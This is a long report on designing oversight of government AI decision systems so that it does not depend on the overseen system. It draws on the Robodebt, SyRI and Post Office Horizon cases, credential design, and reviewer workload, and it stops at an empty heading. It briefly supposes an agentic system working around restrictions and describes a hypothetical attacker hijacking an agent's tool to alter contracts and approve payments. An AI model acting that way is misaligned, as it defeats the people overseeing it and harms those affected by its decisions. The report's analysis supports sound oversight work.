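# Designing human oversight of government AI systems that is independent of the system overseen

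## What it means for oversight to be independent of the system

Public bodies increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to prepare, recommend or make decisions about benefits, taxes, visas and penalties. Human oversight is the usual safeguard. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires that people oversee high-risk AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system's operation and output, and intervene when necessary, to make harm less likely and less severe. The paper also warns that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

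Oversight can fail because it depends on the system being overseen. If the people in charge monitor the system on its own screens, and any stop button they have was built by its vendor, the screens and the button may fail when the system does.

An *AI-assisted administrative decision* is a decision by a public body about a person or firm in which an AI system gathers the facts, recommends the outcome or makes the decision. The *overseen system* is the AI model and the software, data feeds, logs, screens and vendor services through which it produces decisions. The *overseeing body* is the office, regulator, auditor, ombudsman or court that has authority over the overseen system.

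*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government systems into five types: rules that programmers write by hand, learned models whose logic an expert can read, learned models whose logic is opaque, general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots, and agentic systems, which carry out tasks over several steps. It does not define AI, because widely cited papers have used the word for all five. Hand-coded rules also belong in the discussion because oversight can fail even when a system is simple, and opaque models are no easier to oversee. Australia's Robodebt scheme, one of the best-documented failures of oversight in this field, ran on little more than a division by 26.

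### One claim, from application to payment

A part-time shop worker applying for a housing benefit might fill in an online form and upload her lease and three payslips. Software reads the documents and records her rent, wages and the relevant dates in a database. The system then fetches other agencies' records about her, such as tax records and her employer's wage reports. A person could compare the payslips with the database entries at this stage, if someone has kept the payslips. Errors made here are hard to spot later because every later screen shows the entries rather than the original documents.

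Next the model compares her income with the legal limit and recommends a refusal. A caseworker may see the recommendation and a summary of evidence the system selected, then accept or change the recommendation. In a fully automated service, no caseworker sees it. This stage is the best place to stop a wrong decision, because nothing has yet happened to the claimant.

An approval then goes into a payment file, which the agency sends to a bank overnight, and a person could still hold that file for a few hours. A refusal takes effect when the letter goes out, so a body that can only hold payments will catch some overpayments but no wrong refusals. Once a decision has taken effect, the only remedies are an appeal, a corrected decision or payment of arrears. Correcting the database entry does not undo the harm if the shop worker has borrowed money or lost the flat in the meantime.

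*Inspection* means seeing what the system did, what evidence it relied on, and what it left out. *Intervention* means holding, changing or stopping decisions before or while they take effect. *Reversal* means undoing a decision and its consequences after it has taken effect.

### Holding one power without the others

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives a reason to consider these powers separately. According to the paper, an effective overseer needs all four of the following: epistemic access (roughly, adequate knowledge of the system and its situation), causal power (the ability to change what happens), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Real institutions quite often have only one of the first two.

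Robodebt is a case of reversal without intervention. From 2015 the Australian government used the scheme to recover supposed welfare overpayments. The system divided a person's yearly income from tax records evenly across the year's fortnights. It treated a gap between that average and the person's reported income as a likely debt, which the person then had to disprove. The average was often wrong for casual workers, whose pay varies, and the law did not allow the department to rely on it in this way.

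People could appeal their debts to a tribunal. The Australian judge Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, reports that between 2016 and 2022 the tribunal made 431 first-tier decisions that questioned the legal basis for averaging and about 114 that accepted it in the circumstances. A ruling could cancel one person's debt but could not stop the department from sending more notices. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the department neither appealed them nor followed them. In May 2018, an internal recommendation advised against challenging one ruling because doing so would put the method "squarely into the public arena".

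In the Netherlands, a court intervened against a government system it could not inspect. The scheme, SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), linked files from many agencies to flag people for possible benefit and tax fraud. Civil society groups described it as a dragnet that used deep learning, while the State described it as a comparison of existing files using a simple decision tree. The Hague District Court (2020) could not tell whether the State's description was correct because the State had withheld the risk model and its indicators, arguing that citizens might otherwise adjust their conduct. The court still declared the legislation to have no binding effect, and its public summary of the ruling, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, describes the use of SyRI as "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". Judges can strike down a whole scheme without seeing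 its model, but they cannot identify which people it flagged wrongly.

An overseer can also have the power to inspect a system without the power to change it. The bill that Kyrou described re-establishes Australia's Administrative Review Council, which can inquire into systemic problems in administrative decisions and report to the Attorney-General, who must table the report in Parliament. Kyrou thinks a working Council would probably have publicly recommended ending Robodebt, but the department would have been free to ignore the recommendation.

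### Oversight and control

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes oversight from control, two terms that writers on AI often use interchangeably. Control is operational. People exercise it before or while a system runs, by building a hard limit into the software, approving an output or shutting the system down. Oversight is either part of governance or happens after the fact, as with audits, appeals, liability and incident reports. Control aims to prevent failures, while oversight more often serves to detect them, repair them or give managers a reason to avoid the next one. In these terms, intervention is control, reversal is remedial oversight, and inspection supports both.

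The distinction between oversight and control matters because oversight can prevent harm only if someone has the control to act on what it finds. Manheim and Homewood hold that all oversight also requires the ability to detect failures, so a stop button does little for a person who cannot tell when to press it. Legislators tend to use "human oversight" broadly, to cover inspection, intervention and reversal. That is fine as long as nobody assumes that a person called an overseer can stop the system.

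Manheim and Homewood also criticize the phrase "human in the loop", which can describe a person who ticks a box in a process that wasn't designed to take their judgment into account. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than the evidence warrants, makes this kind of perfunctory approval more likely.

Where to draw the boundary of the system is partly a choice. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a factory line with a human quality inspector, which one can describe as a machine plus a separate check, or as a single system that includes the person. For a benefits agency, the second description is often more accurate. A reviewer is closer to a component of the process than to a check on it when they work from the system's summary, on the system's screen, and under a target for cases cleared.

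### Institutional, informational and technical independence

*Institutional independence* concerns who employs and funds the overseer. Australia's Administrative Review Council lost its funding in the 2015–16 budget, according to Kyrou, and that budget also included Robodebt. Even if the two decisions were unrelated, the arrangement was weak because the government that ran the scheme also decided whether to fund a body that might have criticized it.

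*Informational independence* concerns where the overseer gets its facts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about Australian government agencies, opened an investigation into Robodebt in early 2017, while the department had the scheme on pause. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was consistent with legislation and policy in its operation. The scheme then resumed and ran until shortly after the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law.

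The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that an official intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. An earlier Royal Commission had described how the official, at a meeting in January 2017, did not mention 2014 legal advice that averaging might be inconsistent with the legislation. The Ombudsman later received that advice with a false explanation that the scheme had since changed, but without the instructions to the lawyers that would have shown this to be false. The Ombudsman also received newer, more favorable advice, which the Royal Commission found to be wrong and to reflect pressure on the lawyer who wrote it. It is uncertain whether the full file would have changed the Ombudsman's conclusion. But although the office had its own mandate and legal footing, it relied on the people it was investigating for the facts that mattered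 most.

The same gap can arise in an AI system without anyone lying. If the software fails to read a payslip, and the log records the model's recommendation but not the payslip, an inspector who works from the log will find nothing wrong.

*Technical independence* means that the overseer's commands take effect without relying on the system to carry them out. Suppose a regulator orders a halt to housing benefit refusals. If the agency does this by changing a setting in the vendor's console, the halt lasts only while the console is running and every copy of the model reads the setting. The halt would hold whatever the model does if refusal letters instead went out through a separate mail service that prints nothing without the regulator's approval.

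Strength in one kind of independence does not make up for weakness in another. The judges in The Hague had as much institutional independence as any overseer is likely to get, but they still lacked access to the risk model. An engineer employed by the agency may have a working off switch but also good reasons not to use it, such as needing to keep the job.

### The working test

The practical test for each oversight power is whether it would still work if the system were wrong, switched off or uncooperative. "Uncooperative" here describes behavior, without implying a motive, and covers a vendor who is slow to answer, software that queues a stop command behind other tasks, and an agentic system that works around a restriction while doing its task.

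Two inspectors look into the refusal of the shop worker's claim. The first opens her case in the agency's system. If the software misread her wages, the inspector sees the misread figure. If the system is down, the inspector can't view the case, and if it omits a document from the case view, the inspector can't tell that anything is missing. The second inspector asks the worker for her payslips and her employer for the wage record, which is possible in all three situations.

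Overseers can pass the test without total separation from the system, as long as they have another route when the agency's own data fails. Most will use that data most of the time, because it is quick and usually right, and an inspector who wrote to every employer would finish very few cases. Passing the test does not prove much by itself, since a switch can work flawlessly but go unused for years because nobody saw a reason to use it.

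### How much government AI there is

Official inventories give a rough idea of the scale of government AI use. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) published its consolidated inventory for 2025 in April 2026. It lists 3,611 uses of AI, of which agencies class 445 as "high-impact", according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The Department of Veterans Affairs accounts for 215 of the 445. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 17 uses at the Social Security Administration that support service delivery and benefits processing.

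Estimates of the growth rate differ. GovExec reports that the total number of reported uses rose 105 percent from 1,757 in 2024, while Brookings reports a 69 percent rise, which implies a 2024 total above 2,100. Some of the rise comes from a change in reporting. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, NASA went from 18 uses to 425 largely because it began to list research projects.

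The headline number is too high as a count of current uses because it includes projects that have not started and some, about 9 percent, that agencies have already retired. CDO Magazine puts the uses in deployment or pilot at more than 1,800. The number also misses some uses because the inventory leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify ordinary commercial products without listing each one, unless the use is high-impact.

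Agencies must test high-impact AI before deployment, monitor it and provide an appeal process, among other duties. The high-impact label applies only where AI is the "principal basis" for a decision or action. FedScoop reports that agencies presumed another 110 uses to be high-impact and then ruled that they were not, in many cases because AI was not the principal basis. This threshold seems badly placed for administrative decisions, because a system that recommends refusals to a hurried caseworker may shape nearly every outcome, and the agency could still maintain that the caseworker's judgment was the principal basis. Even among deployed uses that were labeled high-impact, Brookings found that more than 85 percent lacked some of the required information about risk measures.

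Other governments publish smaller lists. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) reports over 400 systems in 42 institutions, from early exploration to full deployment. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, examined all 409 entries and found that 86 percent of the systems were for internal use. They also found that the register obscures the human discretion, training and handling of uncertainty needed to run the systems, which is much of what an overseer would want to know. Britain has published 125 records, according to *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*.

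All of these totals count systems rather than decisions, so a tool that three analysts open on Fridays is one entry, the same as a tool involved in every pension claim in the country.

### The example agency

The inventories do not give a daily volume, so this report uses an invented one. The *example agency* is an imaginary benefits agency that makes 50,000 AI-assisted decisions a day and has 40 reviewers. Each reviewer spends 6.5 hours a day on reviews, and a proper review, with the original documents open beside the system's version, takes ten minutes. These are round numbers for arithmetic, not estimates for any real agency.

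At six reviews an hour, the 40 reviewers can complete 40 × 6.5 × 6 = 1,560 proper reviews a day, or about 3.1 percent of the decisions. If the example agency picks cases for review at random, the shop worker's refusal has about a one in 32 chance of reaching a reviewer. Hiring more reviewers would raise that chance, but budgets may be shrinking. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that a US Agriculture Department IT official described keeping a human in the loop as "untenable" because of cuts.

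## Mapping where oversight relies on the system it oversees

A proper review at the example agency needs the original documents open beside the system's version, but the same software may store the documents, select the case for review and control what appears on the reviewer's screen. The first task in building or judging oversight is therefore to find out who supplies each thing the review needs.

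### How to draw the map

The mapping starts with a list of every act of oversight. An act is something a person does at a particular moment, such as opening a refused claim, holding the nightly payment file or hearing an appeal. An entry like "the caseworker provides oversight" is too vague to trace.

The map lists what the person needs for each act, which is mostly data, a screen, a log, a performance measure, an access right, a vendor's service or staff time. It then names who supplies each item and marks those supplied by the overseen system or an organization that operates it, including the agency and its vendors.

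It helps to trace each item further back than seems necessary. The shop worker uploaded her payslip herself, but the reviewer opens it through a link on the case screen, and the vendor's software decided which claim to attach it to. If the software attached it to a stranger's claim, the reviewer sees a claim without a payslip, and the refusal for missing evidence looks correct. The payslip therefore gets a mark. A mark means only that the act fails the working test unless the person has another route. The item may be correct, and the agency may not need to replace it.

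### How practical power moves away from the person who signs

Some marked items matter more than others. Niu (2026) argues in *The Chancellor Trap* that formal sign-off can stay with an official while practical power moves to whatever selects, ranks and drafts the file. This happens when checking a draft takes much more effort than approving it. At the example agency, a proper review takes ten minutes and a click takes a second or two. If the system is usually right, clicking is a sensible use of a caseworker's time, so power can shift without anyone intending it.

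Niu identifies four points where an intermediary can capture power, and illustrates three of them from the history of imperial China.

Routing determines what reaches the decision-maker, and in what order. The Tang emperors used court eunuchs to carry urgent military messages, and the eunuchs gradually gained the authority to put some reports ahead of others. They had little need to forge reports, because a famine report that arrived after the emperor had approved a campaign could not affect that decision. Niu's modern equivalent is software that searches a large file and passes only the top-ranked documents to a language model. In the shop worker's case, the system does the same when it chooses which evidence goes into the caseworker's summary.

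Whoever drafts a decision sets the default. After a Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister in 1380, secretaries began attaching a proposed reply to each document that reached the throne. The emperor could reject any draft, but then he had to work out an answer himself. A caseworker who rejects an AI system's recommendation to refuse an application is in much the same position.

Measures of success can also replace the goal they stand for. Niu gives the example of an American health algorithm that used the cost of past care to estimate medical need. It therefore gave sicker Black patients too low a priority until outside researchers examined that choice. Government buyers often lack the figures to notice such a problem. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) read 39 fact sheets that vendors had completed for American local governments. Twenty-one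 sheets gave no performance results, although 18 of them mentioned a metric, and no vendor reported a test on a public dataset. Vendors completed the sheets voluntarily and some were public, so a buyer might learn more in private negotiations.

The last point is the penalty for dissent. A minister at the Qin court presented a deer to the emperor, called it a horse, and later prosecuted the officials who had called it a deer. Officials today face milder penalties. A caseworker who wrongly overrides the system takes the blame personally, while one who follows it can blame the tool.

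These stories illustrate a mechanism but are weak evidence about software. Niu picked the dynasties because each isolates one bottleneck, and the eunuchs had private interests that a ranking formula lacks. The argument still holds despite this difference because it depends only on how much effort checking takes.

Niu proposes a remedy for each point: logging the evidence that the system excluded, forcing a pause before high-stakes approvals, letting a separate safety office block releases, and pairing each draft with a mandatory counter-argument. But Niu would have the overseen system generate the counter-arguments, so they are marked on the map like anything else the system supplies. If the software has misread the payslip, both the draft and the counter-argument will start from the wrong wage.

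### Why a clean record proves little

Niu also tests whether digital administration makes failures less visible, using data on ten advanced industrial democracies from 2016 to 2024. For each country and year, Niu checks whether the AI Incident Database, a public collection built from press reports and similar sources, contains at least one incident. Niu then tests whether this is related to the country's score the previous year on a United Nations index of online government services. The model uses 80 observations and compares each country with itself over time, allowing for a trend common to all countries.

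Higher scores were associated with fewer years in which the database recorded any incident (coefficient −1.004, standard error 0.498, p < 0.10). The index runs from 0 to 1, and a rise of 0.1 corresponds to a probability of a recorded incident in a given year that is about ten percentage points lower. A second model also shows a negative association (p < 0.05), but it can use only countries where the outcome changed from year to year, which leaves 48 observations from six countries.

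Niu found no clear link between online services and the number of incidents per million people, and takes this as a sign that digitization affects whether failures surface but not their scale once they do. It is hard to give that result much weight because Niu describes the model as covering only cases with a recorded incident, yet the reported results use all 80 observations, including country-years with no incidents.

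The sample has so few countries that a change in press coverage in one or two of them could create or erase the main result. A more serious problem is that an incident enters the database only if something went wrong and somebody outside found out, so a fall in recorded incidents could mean fewer failures or fewer discoveries. A larger sample would not solve this. The database also includes failures by private companies, which are weak evidence of how a government handles its own. Niu acknowledges that the test can't rule out that highly digitized administrations are simply safer.

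The same ambiguity arises within a single agency. Suppose the example agency reports no wrong refusals in March. It may have made none, or the software may have misread 200 payslips, the reviewers seen the misread figures, and the claimants not appealed because they never learned why they were refused. The report would be the same either way, and a better dashboard drawing on the same database entries would not help. Niu points out that Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly pursued parents for fraud, both built up in highly digitized countries with little public attention at first. These cases show that serious harm can occur when few problems are reported, but not how often it does.

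Override rates have a similar weakness. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests monitoring how often officials reject the system's recommendation, and treats an official who never does as evidence that meaningful oversight is missing. At 39 reviews a day, one reviewer at the example agency handles 7,800 cases in 200 working days. If one case in a hundred were visibly wrong, an attentive reviewer would override about 78, so zero overrides would be alarming. But a reviewer who read every case closely would also override none if the screen repeated the system's mistakes.

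### A map of a Dutch benefits tool

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) includes a map of this kind for Avola, a real benefits tool. Avola applies benefit law as a set of coded rules and recommends whether a person qualifies, and a caseworker makes the final decision. The Dutch city that uses it, unnamed in the study, describes it in a public algorithm register.

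The eight participants were four city employees, two researchers from the municipal ombudsman's office and two staff members of civil society organizations. The authors sketched a first map, largely from the register, and six of the participants then corrected it on large sheets of paper in two workshops.

Each group noticed different gaps. City staff added the politicians who approve the tool. These politicians rely on risk assessment results that the tool's own product owner helps report. The civil society staff asked which version of the software those assessments covered, and whether Avola's incident reports described individual cases or were just technical logs. The ombudsman's researchers added the least, but one of them observed that the contact between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map.

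The paper then uses the map in a safety-engineering method that looks for ways a control can fail. In one scenario, a government database that Avola checks holds out-of-date information about a claimant, because the claimant hasn't updated it or a server has failed. Avola applies the law correctly to this information and recommends a refusal. The caseworker could catch the error but may see little reason to doubt a tool that simply "implements the law". Time may be short, and disagreeing may mean writing a justification for quality assurance staff to check, an everyday example of Niu's cost of dissent. The caseworker accepts the recommendation, and an eligible person gets no benefit. A human decision adds little protection here because the caseworker and the tool rely on the same data.

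A complaint might not expose the pattern either, since it goes back to the caseworker handling the case. According to the city's impact assessment, nobody tracked error metrics, and errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". Incident reports go to the vendor. An ombudsman who asked how the city had checked the coded rules would find "legal tests" mentioned but not explained.

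These scenarios are hypothetical, and the assessment found no evidence of fundamental rights violations. No caseworkers, claimants or developers took part, so the people who know most about daily use had no chance to correct the map. The map identifies places where an error could get through but doesn't estimate how many errors do. The workshops still revealed dependencies that the register alone did not, which is a good reason to include outsiders when drawing a map.

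### Depending on vendors for logs, versions and models

An agency can legally own its data and still need a vendor's help to read it. Britain's Post Office was in this position with Horizon, the branch accounting system behind the wrongful prosecution of many postmasters. Horizon was conventional software, but the problem would be the same with an AI system.

The contract required Fujitsu, which ran Horizon, to keep an audit trail that nobody could alter or delete. Patterson's *Third Corporate Statement of Fujitsu Services Limited* (2023) describes how the Post Office obtained this data in the mid-2000s. The Post Office sent Fujitsu a request, and a Fujitsu analyst searched the archive, selected the fields, exported them to a spreadsheet and mailed a disc. The archive also had gaps. In 2001 Fujitsu found that audit tapes for six days in August 2000 had failed at both data centers, and a courier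 then lost one of the tapes. Other archives reportedly narrowed the gap to one day. Under later retention rules, Fujitsu disposed of the archived 2004 data for the branch of Lee Castleton, a postmaster in a civil court case with the Post Office. Patterson, a Fujitsu director, could not confirm that the extracts alone would have let a postmaster tell whether Horizon was working correctly.

Nearly two decades after Castleton's case, the Post Office could see 12 months of data itself but still had to ask Fujitsu for anything older. According to the Post Office's *Letter from BSFf to Inquiry relating to process of making ARQ request* (2024), its contract included 720 requests a year, further requests cost £225 each, and a reply typically took two to six weeks. If the example agency had the same allowance and each request fetched one decision, it could check about three decisions per working day.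 In Walton and Oldnall's *Email chain between Daniel Walton, Simon Oldnall and others* (2024), a Post Office director warned Fujitsu that a backlog of requests could delay redress for people waiting for compensation. In *Email from Daniel Walton to Simon Oldnall* (2024), Walton recalls that Fujitsu had also proposed a form confirming the purpose of each request, but the Post Office rejected it. A vendor that receives such a form learns what an investigator is looking for.

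Sometimes an agency can see a log only if it buys a more expensive license. In 2023 the US State Department discovered an intrusion into its email through a log of which messages someone had opened. *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023), by CISA and the FBI, states that they knew of no other log that would have revealed the intrusion. At the time, Microsoft offered that log only with its premium audit product, according to ISACA's *Unlocking Lessons Learned From the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*. Microsoft later extended it to government customers on a cheaper license.

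An AI vendor's logs could leave similar gaps. If the vendor deleted them after 30 days, an agency that relied on them would have no logs to show a claimant who appealed in the sixth week. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examines 20 ways to monitor AI models in use, verify what they do or enforce limits on them, and finds that commercial providers already run the underlying technology for 15. The assurance this technology gives varies substantially, so an agency still has to ask what its own vendor records and for how long.

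To reproduce a decision, an auditor needs the versions of the model, rules and settings in use when it was made. The auditor may depend on the vendor even to find out which old versions still exist. During the postmasters' lawsuit, the Post Office had to apologize to the court because Fujitsu had given it inaccurate information about whether older versions of some technical documents were available.

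Access to the model itself can also end for reasons unrelated to benefits. *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government 'for the People'?* (Goodwin and Salem, 2026) describes a dispute that began when Anthropic refused to let its Claude model be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The US Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk, and the government announced a six-month phaseout of its products in federal agencies, which it later softened. Claude also runs inside products from Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon, so an agency may depend on it without having a contract with Anthropic. A map should therefore name the model underneath each product. Otherwise an agency might buy a second tool to check the first without realizing that both use the same model.

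Contracts can reduce some of this dependence. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* recommends audit rights, data access for outside overseers, and portability so that an agency can change suppliers. It also suggests that governments may need to build their own systems for core functions, and predicts that vendors will resist audits by citing trade secrets.

### The example agency's map

Suppose the example agency buys its case system from one vendor, which rents the model from another company. Everything in the second and third columns of the agency's map then gets a mark.

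| Act of oversight | From the system or its vendors | From the agency | From elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer checks a refusal | Choice of case, case screen, stored payslips | Login, ten minutes of staff time | Nothing |
| Manager tracks the error rate | Accuracy report, log of overrides | Definition of an error | Nothing |
| Manager halts refusals | Vendor's console, engineer on call | Authority to give the order | Nothing |
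| Finance office holds the nightly payments | Payment file | Staff on duty | Bank's agreement to wait |
| Ombudsman investigates a pattern of complaints | Decision log | Access to the log, staff's answers | Complaints from claimants |
| Tribunal hears an appeal | Summary of evidence, version used that day | Case file | Claimant's payslips, employer's wage record |
| Agency reverses a batch of wrong refusals | List of affected decisions | Staff time, money for arrears | Nothing |

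Four of the seven acts have nothing in the last column, including the check that reviewers carry out 1,560 times a day. The bank can hold a payment file without trusting anything in it, but it can't tell which payments are wrong. The tribunal has the best independent evidence, but it sees only the cases of people who appeal.

Improving the reviewers' row would take fairly little extra time. Suppose reviewers phoned the claimant in one case out of ten to compare the payslip figures, and each call took ten minutes. The average review would take 11 minutes instead of ten, and the daily total would fall from 1,560 to about 1,418. About 140 of those reviews would then include evidence that did not come through the system.

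## Why access credentials may not be enough as decisions multiply

On the example agency's map, the agency supplies a login and ten minutes of staff time, both of which a reviewer needs to check a refusal. The login is easy to provide and easy to show to an auditor who asks whether anyone oversees the system. The staff time is much harder to provide, and an auditor can't tell from a list of logins whether the reviewer ever got it.

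### How a credential works

A *credential* is a login, key, token or certificate that proves to a computer system that its holder may do certain things. Suppose an ombudsman wants an inspector to review housing benefit refusals. An administrator at the agency creates an account that lets the inspector read case files but not change them. The inspector signs in with a password and a security key. A login server checks both and issues a token, a short piece of signed data that the inspector's browser sends with every later request. Many services issue tokens using a standard called OAuth. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes an OAuth token as expressing consent, scope and duration, meaning that someone entitled to grant access has granted it for certain actions and for a certain time.

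When the inspector opens the shop worker's file, the case system checks that the token is genuine, hasn't expired and covers reading this file. It then displays the file and logs the account, the time and the action. The token expires after perhaps an hour, and the login server issues another if the account is still active. The administrator can end access sooner by revoking the token or closing the account, but a case system that checks only the signature and expiry time will keep accepting a revoked token until it expires.

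These checks establish that whoever holds the inspector's credential may enter, but not that the inspector has time to read the file, that the file is complete, or that pressing "hold" will stop the refusal letter. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, a report on a workshop of 30 experts, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) argue that an effective overseer needs causal power, knowledge, authority to act, and procedures for escalating and correcting problems. A login can contribute to power and knowledge but guarantees neither. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, warn of reviewers who can approve an action but can't meaningfully intervene. They want reviewers to have the authority to pause a workflow, cut off an AI agent's tools and force a return to manual work.

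### What a token leaves out of a legal power

An overseer's powers usually come from a statute, which a computer can't check. *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, by Bucci and Lu, examines what happens when an organization turns legal authority into something software can process. The paper is an unratified draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, which develops identity standards. It distinguishes authority, the legitimate right to act, from the technical ability to act. A credential may record that its holder can perform a class of actions but omit the conditions, purposes and limits of the original grant. A system can then act within its technical permissions and still depart from what the person who granted them intended.

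Suppose the law lets an official refuse housing benefit only after considering the claimant's explanation. The official's access token gives them permission to decide housing claims, and the case system accepts the refusal whether or not anyone read the explanation.

The inspector's powers can shrink in the same way. A statute might entitle the ombudsman to any relevant document and oblige staff to answer questions. The token only permits reading case files, so it doesn't cover the emails in which managers chose the income rule or require anyone to answer questions. If agency staff come to treat the token as the full extent of the inspector's rights, the ombudsman has lost part of a legal power without any change in the law. Bucci and Lu's analysis is conceptual and doesn't measure how often such gaps cause harm, but the gaps are hard to avoid because no list of permissions can include everything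 in a statute.

### Weaknesses at any volume

Some problems with credentials would affect even an agency that made only ten decisions a day. One is that the agency or its vendor issues the inspector's login and can therefore narrow, delay or withdraw it. This can happen without bad faith, as when a common security rule that closes accounts unused for 90 days locks out an inspector who visits twice a year.

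Another problem is that someone else decides what an overseer can see after logging in. The Post Office had its own access to Horizon data, but only for the last 12 months. With AI agents, Jenkins and colleagues note, a supervisor may see only the final output when the error occurred in an earlier search or subtask, and another organization may control the logs of that step. A higher volume of decisions doesn't make either problem worse in principle, because an inspector who sees a misread wage in one file is no better informed than one who sees 200 of them.

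### Under 19 seconds a case

Access credentials don't give reviewers more time. The example agency's 40 reviewers can properly review only about 3 percent of its decisions. If a manager ordered them to review all 50,000, each reviewer would have to clear 1,250 cases a day, and their combined 936,000 seconds a day would allow just under 19 seconds a case. In that time, a reviewer might be able to read the recommendation and a line or two of the summary, but couldn't open a lease and three payslips.

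The agency would need about 1,280 reviewers, 32 times as many as it has, to give every case ten minutes. It could instead slow the system down. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer and requiring the organization to delay decisions, pause less important agents or add staff when the load exceeds it. But the agency's 40 reviewers would need 32 working days to clear one day's decisions, and people would wait weeks for help with their rent. The agency can also review only a sample, which leaves 48,440 decisions a day unread.

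The number of officials with logins doesn't affect any of these calculations. If the agency gave 1,000 more officials access to the case system but no time off from their other work, it would still manage 1,560 proper reviews.

Reviewers may not use even the time they have. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues (2025) expect people who supervise AI agents to face thousands of permission requests and to start approving them by reflex. Jenkins and colleagues compare this to cookie banners on websites, which people learned to click away. The comparison is imperfect because a caseworker whose decision affects whether someone can pay the rent has more reason to look closely than a website visitor does, but a queue of cases may still push the caseworker to approve quickly. Approvals after 19 seconds and after ten minutes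 can leave identical entries in the log unless the agency also records how long the file was open.

### What agencies do when they run short of reviewers

Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, called a human in the loop "untenable". At a conference in Washington on October 21, 2026, he said "we just don't have the resources anymore", as Will reports. The department had lost 21 percent of its workforce in 2025, according to *Under Trump, the Department of Agriculture Has Ditched Conservation and Climate Efforts* (Gustin and Aldhous, 2026).

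Rojas wanted AI agents to have "minimal privileges, minimal role". He would let them work without a person only where an agency had a sound risk management framework, had analyzed its networks and kept a well-protected buffer zone between them and the outside. Continuous monitoring of the networks and tools would replace approval. These sensible security measures limit the damage a faulty or hijacked agent can do, but they don't show whether a refusal was correct. An agent with minimal privileges still needs permission to refuse a claim if that is its job, and a wrong refusal looks like normal traffic to a network monitor. Rojas also said the tools would do the work "and then report back to us", so the overseer's information would come from the system being overseen. He was speaking as a security lead about IT in general, so his remarks don't show how the department decides farm payments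 or food benefits.

Officials from other agencies at the event described different approaches. Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection favored keeping humans in the loop. The National Institutes of Health is building shared infrastructure so it can apply policies and data rules to its AI tools. The National Nuclear Security Administration permits only specific models and monitors them continuously. The State Department teaches new foreign service officers how they may and may not use AI, and the Library of Congress supports staff experiments in a separate test environment. Of these approaches, only Phogat's involves a person checking individual decisions.

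The Australian government's *Agentic AI addendum introduction* allows a "human-on-the-loop" model, in which the system runs by itself while people watch and can step in. It requires the system to generate reasoning logs that people can audit, but those logs would come from the system under review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that approving each action of a long-running agent is "impossible by construction", and recommends reserving individual approval for high-value cases and vulnerable people. That helps an agency whose cases are mostly trivial, but a benefits agency has so many vulnerable claimants that it could follow the advice and still have too few reviewers.

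### AI agents that use officials' rights

A caseworker who can't keep up may hand part of the job to an AI agent. The agent needs the same tax records and case files as the caseworker, and the easiest way to provide them is to let it use her token. *AI Identity* (2026) traces this practice to OAuth and similar standards, which were designed for human users. Agents act long after any person has logged in and call many services during one task. An organization that applies the standards unchanged tends to let the agent reuse a user's token or to give it a key that grants broad access and never changes.

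If an AI agent replays a caseworker's access token to open 900 files in a morning, the log attributes all of them to her, and an auditor can't tell which ones she read. South and colleagues recommend a token that names both the official who delegated the right and the agent that used it, which makes the record accurate for a single handover. But an agent may pass a subtask to a second agent, which passes part of it to a third, and *AI Identity* finds that no widely deployed token format carries a verifiable record of the whole chain.

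Standards bodies are still at an early stage of work on identity and authorization for AI agents. In a 2026 concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked the public how to handle agents that act on someone's behalf, and how to limit an agent to the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. The institute's cybersecurity center (NCCoE) has since published a summary of the replies, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, but it is still collecting comments and hasn't issued a practice guide.

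An attacker can also exploit an agent's broad access rights. The Australian Signals Directorate, with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, describes a hypothetical case in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). An organization gives a procurement agent wide access to its finances, email and contracts, and checks the agent's permissions only once, at deployment. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The audit log looks legitimate because every entry carries the trusted agent's identity. The agencies advise organizations to use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which seems to exclude deciding benefit claims.

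### Access lists that nobody keeps current

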